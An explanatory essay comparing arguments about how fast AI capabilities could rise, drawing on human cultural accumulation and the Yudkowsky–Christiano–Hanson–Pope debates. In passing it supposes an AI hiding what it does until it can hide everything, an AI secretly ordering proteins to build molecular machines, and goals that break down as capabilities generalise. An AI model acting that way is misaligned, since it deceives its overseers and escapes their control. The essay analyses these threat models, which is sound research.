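# How fast AI capabilities could rise once AI outpaces human cultural accumulation

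## What takeoff and cultural accumulation mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to the length of this period, and writers have considered lengths from minutes to centuries. Many of their arguments start from a comparison with human history. Human power grew quickly, by evolutionary standards, once people could learn what earlier generations knew, add to it and pass it on. Researchers call this process cumulative cultural evolution, or cultural accumulation. An AI that added to knowledge faster than human culture does might bring a similar or sharper rise in capabilities. How long the rise would take and how soon it would reach physical limits are open questions, and people disagree about them partly because they use the same words for different things.

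### Measures of takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to go from a machine of roughly human level to one whose intellect vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to the research group AI Impacts in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*.

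The problem with this measure is that both its endpoints, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, are "very slippery", as Cotra (2026) puts it in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. AGI usually means AI that can do more or less any cognitive task a human can, but Cotra suspects that people who expect it within a year or two often have a mild version in mind. Measuring from a weaker AI makes the takeoff look longer, even if the rest of the forecast stays the same.

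In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) deliberately starts measuring takeoff at an earlier point than Bostrom does. He counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they prioritized it. "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run a copy of the AI for every person doing the work. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but AI of that kind could already add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. His median estimate was about three years, and he guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than another year. Most of what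 he calls takeoff therefore happens before the point where Bostrom starts measuring.

To describe the distance between 20% and 100%, Davidson uses effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If the algorithms of 2025 get ten times as much out of each arithmetic operation as those of 2020 did, then one operation in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run at any time,

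effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. That is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he found anything from one to eight plausible. On his simplest estimate, human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would take eight years. His median is shorter mainly because AI takes over part of the research along the way. Effective compute treats every advance in software as if it were a larger supply of chips, so it can't represent a new kind of AI that older methods couldn't match with any amount of computing.

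Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based only on economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth, because output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. AI Impacts searched the historical record for cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Another such case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual but would have precedents, if estimates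 of Stone Age world output are reliable.

Output can also lag behind the technology, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the world economy and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. Total output rises by 9% in the first year, by 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. Output does not complete a four-year doubling before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as "fast" under Christiano's test, even though the AI sector's growth rate has not changed. Christiano's expectations have also changed since 2018. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now predicts very rapid progress very soon, so his old label should not be taken as his present view.

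Newer measures of takeoff differ again. Cotra prefers to measure how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff to superintelligence. Its co-author Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that this takes under a year and a 60% chance that it takes under three. Davidson's report uses a different start and end point, so comparing its three-year figure with Lifland's wouldn't be very informative.

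### Fast does not mean discontinuous

Speed and smoothness are separate, though the debate has often conflated them. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) uses the researcher Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity, which is an advance that lands substantially above the trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. If scores on a test had been rising by two points a year and a new system beat the trend by twenty, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. An AI whose capability had been doubling every month for years would become about 4,000 times more capable in the next twelve months by staying on trend, with no discontinuity.

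Barnett also notes that whether a change counts as continuous depends on how much of the past is included in the trend. For example, someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth.

A smooth takeoff may produce the strongest AI systems sooner than a sharp one. If weak AI already speeds up research a little, and somewhat better AI speeds it up more, those systems arrive earlier than they would if AI were no help until a late breakthrough. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word "slow" for this reason and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth rise in capabilities can also look sudden to people outside the AI companies. In the fast scenario that Cotra describes, AI capabilities rise rapidly but smoothly for years, while outsiders see little change in physical technology.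 They then see centuries' worth of change within months.

### How culture accumulates

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, break cumulative cultural evolution into four steps. An individual comes up with a new or altered behaviour, usually by learning independently and sometimes by accident. Others learn it from that individual. The behaviour improves their performance. The first three steps then repeat, with each improvement building on the last, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello likened to a ratchet. For example, the !Kung of the Kalahari know which plants are edible in which season, where to find water and how to make arrow poison, and no single person could have worked all of this out in a lifetime.

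Accumulation stops if any step is missing. Without transmission, what an individual has learned is lost when it dies. Without further improvement, there is only a tradition. Mesoudi and Thornton mention meerkat pups that learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a behavior that then developed no further. Invention can also be missing. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a string-pulling trick spread from one knowledgeable bumblebee to most of a colony's foragers, although hardly any bee could discover it without help.

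How long a skill lasts depends heavily on how accurately people copy it. If each learner picks up a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts on average for about 1/(1 − *p*) links in the chain of learners. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that from 10 links to 20, which gives people twice as long to improve the skill. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this doubling to argue that culture becomes abruptly more useful as copying improves.

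Humans may not be the only species to meet all four conditions. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, homing pigeons flew in pairs, and the experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird with a novice. After five "generations", the routes were shorter than those of birds that had made the same trip repeatedly. But a route has one best version, and improvement stops once the birds find it. Human culture branches, and people combine ideas from different branches, which seems to be a large part of why it has kept improving.

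The definitions are not settled. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, complain that experimenters often confuse a group solving a puzzle faster than a person working alone with a group solving one that the person could never have solved. Strictly, only the second shows culture accumulating. A similar confusion appears in discussions of AI.

### Genes, culture and machine training

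Like cultural accumulation, genetic evolution builds on its earlier results, and AI training does too, in a way. The three processes differ in what stores the information, how it is copied and how long each cycle takes.

| | Genetic evolution | Cultural accumulation | Machine training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stores it | DNA | Brains, habits, tools and writing | Numerical weights in a neural network |
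| How it copies | Reproduction, with random mutations | Imitation, teaching and reading, with losses at each step | Copying a file, exactly and as often as the hardware allows |
| Length of a cycle | A generation, about 20 years in humans | Minutes for a simple trick, years for a craft | Typically weeks or months for a large training run |

Each person has to learn a skill from scratch, which can take many years. Singh and colleagues cite adze-makers in New Guinea who may need ten years or more to reach the highest level of skill, and Ache hunters in Paraguay whose marksmanship does not peak until age 40.

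Even so, culture changes far faster than genes. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection updates genes once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster. This rough calculation assumes both that one part in 10,000 lasts and that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. But the underlying point doesn't depend on the exact number. As Pope writes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, steady gains in brain power mattered little until culture let the results of learning accumulate.

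Machine training is harder to classify than the table suggests. Developers can copy a finished model perfectly and at almost no cost, which no human teacher can match. But they commonly train a new generation of models from scratch, carrying over data, code and knowledge of which methods worked. A research community passes these on, and to the extent that its members are still people, progress in AI is itself a case of human cultural accumulation.

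### Two ways to outpace culture

An AI could outpace human culture by absorbing recorded knowledge faster than any person can, or by adding new knowledge faster than humanity as a whole does. Language models do the first, since a training run of a few months covers more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. But an AI that could only absorb knowledge would catch up with what humans have recorded and then advance only as fast as humans added to it.

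*Is there a culture overhang?* suggests that AI might rise rapidly to the edge of what people know and slow down shortly after. (An overhang is a large unused resource that lets capabilities jump once something unlocks it.) Human culture has adapted over time to be easy to learn, so it should be easy for machines too if they learn in a broadly similar way. While it lasted, the rapid rise could look very much like the start of a takeoff.

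The debate is therefore about whether AI can add new knowledge faster than humanity does. The line between new and existing knowledge is blurred, because so much human invention combines existing ideas. Mesoudi and Thornton cite research finding that patents that combine two or more earlier patents have become far more common than those that do not. An AI trained on much of what humans have written is well placed to find such combinations, and some of them will be new knowledge by any reasonable standard. For these additions to accumulate, later systems must also be able to build on them.

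### Good's argument and the four positions

The classic reason to expect AI to do this, and at an increasing rate, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

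The date was wrong, and "unquestionably" was too strong. Good's argument establishes that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much or how quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that one designs a successor 5% better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. The improvements never end, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The AI Futures Project notes that a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before. Whether this loop, now called recursive self-improvement, would behave that way is an empirical question on which people disagree.

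Those who expect a sudden rise think AI will escape the limits that short lives, slow speech and imperfect copying place on human culture, and will pull far ahead before anyone has time to respond. Those who expect a gradual rise think weaker AI will transform the economy before stronger AI arrives. Christiano held this view in 2018, partly because of an argument about chimpanzees. Those who expect a compressed takeoff think automating AI research will squeeze many years of progress into one or a few. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) takes this view. Those who expect a slow takeoff doubt there will be an explosion, because they think experiments, factories and institutions will hold the pace down however capable AI becomes. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement.

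## The case for a sudden rise: AI escapes the limits on human culture

Good's argument leaves open how much each machine would improve on the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the improvements to be large and quick. Their main evidence is what happened when evolution produced slightly better apes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the fullest case for this view. Put together from that report and their later writing, the argument has four steps:

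1. Small changes to the brains of apes produced a species that built a civilization.
2. Civilization still runs on those brains. Their neurons are slow, they exchange ideas through the narrow channel of speech, and each one needs a long education and eventually dies.
3. An AI could escape every one of these limits. It could also redesign itself, which no human brain has been able to do.
4. The ability that took people from hand axes to spacecraft should therefore compound much faster in an AI.

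Few people dispute that human brains are slow and mortal. The disagreement is over whether changes to the brain drove the rise in human capabilities, and whether freeing an AI from human limits would produce a comparable gain.

### The evidence from evolution

In a debate over takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain but less than a tenth of our impact on the world. These numbers are figures of speech rather than measurements. But natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes after the two lineages split, so a limited number must have been enough to open up a huge range of abilities. Brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals could later design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do.

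Yudkowsky sees no sign in the fossil record that each further gain in intelligence was harder to achieve than the last. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If the difficulty had been rising steeply, the later step should have taken much longer. He admits that this comparison is very crude, so he also relies on brain size. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. As the brain's wiring became more efficient, brains could have shrunk and used less energy. They grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it required.

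The mathematics of natural selection also limits how much the gains from successive brain improvements can have shrunk. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the population. The spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and 100,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 768 generations, or roughly 15,000 years. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance drops to 0.6% and the spread takes ten times as long. If each brain improvement had raised reproductive success much less than the one before, human evolution would soon have stalled.

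This evidence concerns reproductive success, which differs from problem-solving ability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if people competed for the cleverest mates, a tiny difference in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage. He also thinks that selection on brains probably intensified over time, which could hide some increase in how much each gain required, though he sees little room for such an increase. The evidence does count against the idea that a somewhat better mind always needs vastly more resources, but it doesn't show how fast AI would improve.

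### Why this view treats culture as a product of reasoning

Chimpanzees also lack language and have very little cumulative culture, so some of the difference that the comparison attributes to brains may come from culture. Yudkowsky sketches one reply, in which chimpanzees' brains are linked by computer so that they can pass skills to one another directly. They would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. On this view, people need general reasoning both to produce a culture like ours and to use it. General minds invented writing and science, which could appear so quickly by evolutionary standards because they needed no new genes.

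Human brains have hardly changed during the whole history of technology, and both sides can use this as evidence. To a critic, it suggests that accumulated knowledge matters more than brains. Yudkowsky thinks it shows how much humanity has been missing. Farming and science made people richer and better informed, but people could never use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better ways of thinking. An AI could use its gains to improve itself in comparable ways.

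Yudkowsky himself raises a more serious objection, that a species may benefit only once from learning to pass on knowledge. Going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what each mind learns might multiply a civilization's output far more than going from 1% to 99%. If so, an AI that communicated perfectly would gain relatively little over humans. He answers that humans may have only barely become able to pass on knowledge. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if the first step was the one that counted.

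The simple model of copying partly supports his view, because the time a skill lasts grows without limit as copying approaches perfection. But books and computer files already preserve a great deal of knowledge almost perfectly, so humans may already have had much of this gain. Christiano and Pope doubt, for different reasons, that we can learn much about AI from the human jump.

### The limits, one at a time

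Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. From these figures and the heat the brain gives off, Yudkowsky estimates that physics would allow the same thinking to run at least a million times faster. A year of thought would take 31 seconds, and the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing would pass in about 21 hours. The estimate covers only thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world. Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will drive an intelligence explosion, because he expects better algorithms to matter more. In his exchange with Christiano, he used the more modest example of an AI that runs some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

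Copying is harder to quantify, because the gain depends on how many copies the available chips can run. Every new scientist needs many years of schooling, most of which repeats work others have already done, whereas developers can duplicate a trained AI. Yudkowsky illustrates what humans lose by being unable to copy skill with a 1999 online chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. The players would presumably have done better if they could have copied skill from one another. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the game, which he says substantially weakens the evidence.

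Adults can't add to their brains or inspect the contents of their own memories. Developers could in principle do both with an AI. In their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano considered a working AI that becomes 100 times larger when its developers give it 100 times as many chips. Yudkowsky assumed the factor of 100 for his example, and nobody knows how much more capable it would make the AI. Among people, brain size correlates only about 0.3 with measured intelligence, and childhood nutrition or other factors may account for part of that.

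Speech is slow, and the listener has to rebuild the speaker's idea. Two AIs of the same design might transfer ideas directly. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the gain from this, but he thinks doing research around the clock would bring a gain of only a "small integer factor", perhaps three or four.

When people die, any knowledge they have not passed on is lost. Their deaths may also help science advance, if the physicist Max Planck was right that new truths are accepted when their opponents die out. Yudkowsky thinks science has to wait for a generation to retire because humans are stubborn, and other kinds of mind need not be.

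Self-modification has no human equivalent and therefore no factor, though Yudkowsky thinks it matters most. He expects the lowest returns from adding more minds, higher returns from making minds larger or faster, and the highest from designing them better. He doubts that extra copies could substitute for a better design, because no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. In his simplest illustration of the feedback, computer speeds double every 18 months when humans do the research. If the researchers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. He calls this version of the argument naive and does not rely on its numbers.

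Multiplying all these factors together would be a mistake, because an astronomer who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for the telescope. Yudkowsky replies that we should picture a high-speed civilization shut in a box with slow internet access, putting all its effort into finding faster ways to act. In his 2013 scenario, an AI learns to predict protein structures, emails laboratories to order custom proteins, and soon has molecular machines that can build better computers.

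AlphaFold 2, a specialized system from Google DeepMind, has since predicted protein structures well enough to replace some laboratory methods, but no such machines followed. Designing a working factory out of proteins is much harder than predicting their shapes, so the scenario could still happen. Yudkowsky seems to have set the threshold too low, though.

### Steep or discontinuous

People who hold this view expect AI capabilities to rise continuously but very steeply, though critics often take them to mean a discontinuous jump. They accept that a slightly weaker AI will come before the powerful one, but they doubt that it will come years before or have much effect in the meantime.

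Yudkowsky explains this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A tiny, continuous increase in *k*, from just below 1 to just above it, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially. If *k* is 0.999, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 370 after 1,000 rounds and to practically none after 10,000. If *k* is 1.001, they grow to about 2,700 after 1,000 rounds and about 22 million after 10,000.

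Yudkowsky used these two values of *k* to answer Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He agreed about the order, but thought the gap might be a month or an hour. Thresholds in the world could have a similar effect. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

Passing the threshold guarantees growth, in a reactor or in AI, but the speed of that growth also depends on how long each generation takes. Fermi's pile ran at a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the same *k* had come from the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, a generation is one turn of the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky expects this to be short, since an AI could rewrite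 its code or rent existing computers without waiting for new chip factories. But if each turn requires months of training and experiments, AI could pass the threshold and still improve at a pace people can follow.

Whether a sudden rise counts as a discontinuity depends partly on the definition. Katja Grace's definition includes any large enough jump above the past trend, even one that looks smooth up close. Yudkowsky expects such a jump in AI's effect on the world. He told Christiano that economic output would stay roughly on trend until AI abruptly ended the world as we know it, partly because regulation would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy.

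### The sharp left turn

This position does not depend on recursive self-improvement. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI starts to work very well in areas far removed from its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares points out that humans outstripped every other animal in abilities such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity without being able to redesign their own minds.

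Soares expects the turn because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He compares good reasoning to a well that a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough. He argues that nothing comparable pulls the system's goals towards what its developers want. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction. Soares therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations while its good behaviour breaks down. His essay is mainly about this breakdown, but someone could reject that prediction and still accept that capabilities will rise suddenly.

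Soares mentions the objection that culture alone gave humans their advantage, but declines to argue against it there. His prediction is also hard to test. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds, and he expects that people have already seen most of the evidence they will get in advance.

### A new kind of AI

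Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also expects a sudden rise that needs no recursive self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that today's language models lack. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface. With essentially the same brain design, people have learned to farm, program computers and run companies. An AI built on a similar algorithm could learn a new job as people do, without a research project to adapt it.

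Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about one consumer gaming chip, and a thousandth of the computing that developers were using for language models in 2022. He thinks superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research once the new approach had produced anything impressive. He puts the figure at millions of person-years in the AI 2027 scenario, which starts from language models. If he is right, the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs almost as soon as someone finds the algorithm. In 2025, he thought this was probably 5 to 25 years away.

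The cortex shows that a very different learning algorithm is possible, but researchers may not find the whole of it at once, and their first version may need a lot of computing power. Byrnes bases his estimate of the computing power needed on his views about what the brain computes, which other researchers may not share. One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that people also took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize.

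Byrnes's route also depends on language models not reaching superintelligence first. He withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau" in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* in early 2026, and said he would not have guessed they could become so powerful. He still expected them to struggle in areas no human had explored. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he had written that people would probably find out quite soon whether language models could reach superintelligence.

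### Hanson's objection

Soares and Byrnes imagine one system or one team pulling far ahead of everyone else. Whether that could happen was one of the main disagreements between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky when they debated the intelligence explosion in late 2008. Hanson thought that growth came from many innovations spread across an economy, not from one mind improving itself. In Yudkowsky's later summary of this position, which Hanson had not confirmed, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that. AIs would sell one another their improvements because that would pay better than keeping them secret, and those that fell behind would catch up cheaply.

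Hanson also expected a fast takeoff. In a blog post earlier in 2008, he listed four past jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he inferred that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. He preferred extrapolating from such patterns to using new theories untested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky answered that human brains of a fixed design had produced the recent trends, so there was little reason to expect those trends to continue once brains improved. He also complained that everyone chose different precedents. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, extrapolated from computer chips and got a different answer.

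Yudkowsky replied that not all innovations can spread from one group to another. Technology crosses borders, which is why no country has left all the others behind. But the genetic changes that improved human brains never reached chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further and further behind. Human brains could not adopt an AI's improved algorithms either, so people might be left behind even if the AIs shared everything among themselves. And if the returns to self-improvement were high enough, a project with a seven-day lead could extend it until no rival could catch up.

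Yudkowsky moved "significantly" towards thinking that Hanson's scenario was at least conceivable, because chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code. But in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he thought events had differed from Hanson's expectations even more than his own predictions had. He cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as cases in which one company had suddenly pulled ahead. Hanson, however, seems to have been more accurate about whether AI projects can learn from one another. The most extreme version of Yudkowsky's scenario assumed designs so different that projects could hardly exchange improvements, but leading developers have mostly settled on variants of a single design, the transformer.

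## The case for a gradual rise: culture explains the human jump

Yudkowsky and Soares take the rise of humans as evidence that a slightly better mind can do enormously more. Christiano and Pope agree that the rise was abrupt, but they doubt that it is good evidence of how AI will improve. Christiano thinks that for a long time natural selection did not favour the abilities that made humans powerful, and then it began to. Pope thinks animals had always learned a great deal, but that what they learned was lost when they died, until culture preserved some of it. Neither sees anything in AI development that would produce the same kind of jump.

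### What natural selection was favouring

Christiano made his argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named it the *changing selection pressures argument*, which is now the title of a wiki entry.

A chimpanzee survives by finding food, avoiding danger and managing its relations with other chimpanzees. Being slightly better at science would not have given it more offspring, so natural selection did little to improve chimpanzees' ability to make technology or build up a culture. Some simple change to their brains might therefore have improved both abilities a great deal. The abilities that help a chimpanzee overlap a little with these two, and Christiano thinks that overlap is the only reason evolution eventually produced humans.

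Culture's eventual value would not have made natural selection favour it early, because selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce now, even if some other trait would help their distant descendants far more. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, whereas culture mostly benefits groups. A hunter who shows a neighbour how to make a better spear helps a competitor. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that language has a similar problem, because a speaker needs a listener who has some reason to trust the speaker. But when circumstances change, a skill that used to bring an individual almost no benefit can become useful, and selection may then quickly come to favour it strongly.

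Christiano generalizes from this that selection gradually improves whatever it selects for, but other properties can change abruptly. For example, phones suddenly became good torches when manufacturers added a bright light for the camera. The human jump also looks smaller if we measure the things chimpanzees evolved to do. Humans may well be better than chimpanzees at many of those too, but by a much smaller margin than at building spacecraft.

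AI developers want useful systems at every stage. If a general ability to reason makes an AI much more useful, they have a strong reason to develop a crude form of it early, even if that makes the AI slower or more expensive. On this view, the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be very different from a real one, because developers would have designed it for useful work from the start. Christiano said in an interview that a brain no smarter than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, might conceivably outdo people at both. He concluded that technological progress would probably speed up dramatically somewhat before AI matched humans in general.

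*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims that Christiano's argument depends on. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture the whole time. The second is that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. We can't test the first directly because we can't rerun evolution. Ngo is more doubtful about the second, because researchers can also overlook a simple improvement for years.

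### Why weaker AI should already matter

Even if both claims hold, they show only that human evolution is a poor guide to AI, so Christiano needs another reason to expect a smooth rise. He draws on the history of technology, where a worse version of a machine tends to come before a better one because it is usually easier to build. He also thinks a somewhat worse version of an extremely capable AI would affect the world almost as much. As he saw it in 2018, people who expected a sudden rise imagined one group about to gain overwhelming power in a world much like that year's. He imagined that weaker AI would already have transformed the world by then.

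Steam engines fit Christiano's pattern. The first ones wasted most of their fuel and could do little except pump water. Engineers improved them step by step, and more than a century passed before one could pull a train. Nuclear weapons are the largest exception he recognizes, which helps explain why Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is a nuclear reactor.

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a technology can contain nearly all the right ideas and have almost none of the effect. For example, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also complained that Christiano explained away the human case and then assumed smooth progress by default, without showing that AI would progress that way.

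Christiano's answer depends on how many people are already working on a problem. If few people are, one capable team can make a large advance. He thought this was roughly what had happened with AlphaGo, when a large company team took over from individual programmers. Once many teams compete and spend heavily, they have found the easy improvements, and each new improvement tends to be small compared with all earlier progress. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars by the time AI could do most AI research.

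So the disagreement is partly about where the important ideas will come from. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers and the builders of the first reactor succeeded in areas where others had invested little. The undiscovered brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects would be another such case. AI has since become one of the most heavily funded technologies in the world, which strengthens Christiano's case for a gradual rise from language models. But that funding is much weaker evidence against a jump from an approach that hardly anyone is funding.

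### What animals lost when they died

Pope attributes the human jump to how knowledge passes between generations. Without culture, each generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes and has to learn everything again. At Pope's rate of two brain updates a second for 20 years, each brain took more than a billion learning steps for every genetic step that evolution kept, and the results of that learning were lost. This ratio is the overhang of about a billion. Culture only had to preserve some of the learning that was already happening.

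Culture would accumulate knowledge faster than genes as long as it preserved more than about one part in a billion of what people learn. Pope assumes that one part in 10,000 survives, which makes culture about 100,000 times faster. There is no common unit for comparing a brain update with a generation of selection, but even if a brain update accumulated only a thousandth as much information, culture would still be about 100 times faster.

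On this account, brains only slightly better than before would have produced a sharp rise in human capabilities once people could pass on a meaningful share of what they knew. Most of the effect would have come from preserving what people learned, and little from the change to the mind that Yudkowsky emphasizes.

The two explanations are compatible. Christiano's explains why selection was slow to favour learning from others, and Pope's explains why so much followed once it did. But Christiano allows that a simple change to a chimpanzee's brain might have made a great difference, which is close to what Yudkowsky believes, while Pope's explanation doesn't require such a change.

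### Why AI training has no comparable overhang

For AI to repeat this history, developers would have to let a model learn for a billion steps, delete it, slightly adjust the design of its successor, and start again. A model that found a way to leave notes for its successor would then suddenly pull ahead. Pope points out that nobody would train AI this way, because it would waste almost all of the computing power.

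Developers test settings on small models and then put most of their effort into a large one. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubted that all the tuning of GPT-4's design used even as much computing power as the final training run. Even if it used 100 times as much, the imbalance would still be ten million times smaller than the one he finds in evolution.

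Researchers have tried training in two nested loops, where the outer loop adjusts how the inner one learns. Pope cites a well-known method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner loop as in the outer one. Later work removed nearly all of the inner loop's computing and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that a difference in computing of even a few orders of magnitude between the loops would be inefficient.

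Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which seems to discard what the previous one learned. Pope replies that there is little to recover, because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all its predecessors together used only about 11% as much as the newest. If each model uses only twice as much, the predecessors together used no more than the newest, so saving all of their training perfectly would at most double the total. These sums cover only training and leave out what models work out while people use them, much of which is lost afterwards.

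Pope compares the evolutionary analogy to worrying that other manufacturers' cars will blow up because one manufacturer's cars sometimes did, when that manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps. The others can learn nothing from its accidents, because they know the cause and their own cars don't have it. If Pope is right about what caused the human jump, the same reasoning applies to AI, and human history is evidence for neither a sudden rise nor a gradual one.

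### Language models start with the culture

The cultural intelligence hypothesis, a prominent explanation of human intelligence in psychology, holds that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees largely because they are better at learning from one another, above all through language. In a widely cited comparison, young children greatly outperformed chimpanzees and other primates at cultural skills such as imitation, but the gap was much smaller on working memory and on understanding simple physical situations. If children started with far better general reasoning, we would expect a wide gap on those tasks too.

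Supporters also point out that children who grew up without human contact show no remarkable abilities. This is weaker evidence, since such children have usually suffered severe neglect, which could damage their development in other ways.

The hypothesis helps to explain why the human rise could reinforce itself. Chimpanzees have very little culture, so they would gain little from being good at learning from it. Because they are bad at learning from it, they don't build up a culture. Once humans escaped this trap, each improvement in learning made culture richer, which made further improvements more valuable.

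Language models were never in the trap, because developers train them on a vast stock of human writing and the training rewards them for using it from the start. A chimpanzee species that suddenly gained both language and a library would become far more capable. A language model already has both, so it can't make a sudden jump by gaining them. The stock of writing also stays roughly the same while the models get better at using it, whereas human culture and the human capacity for culture grew together.

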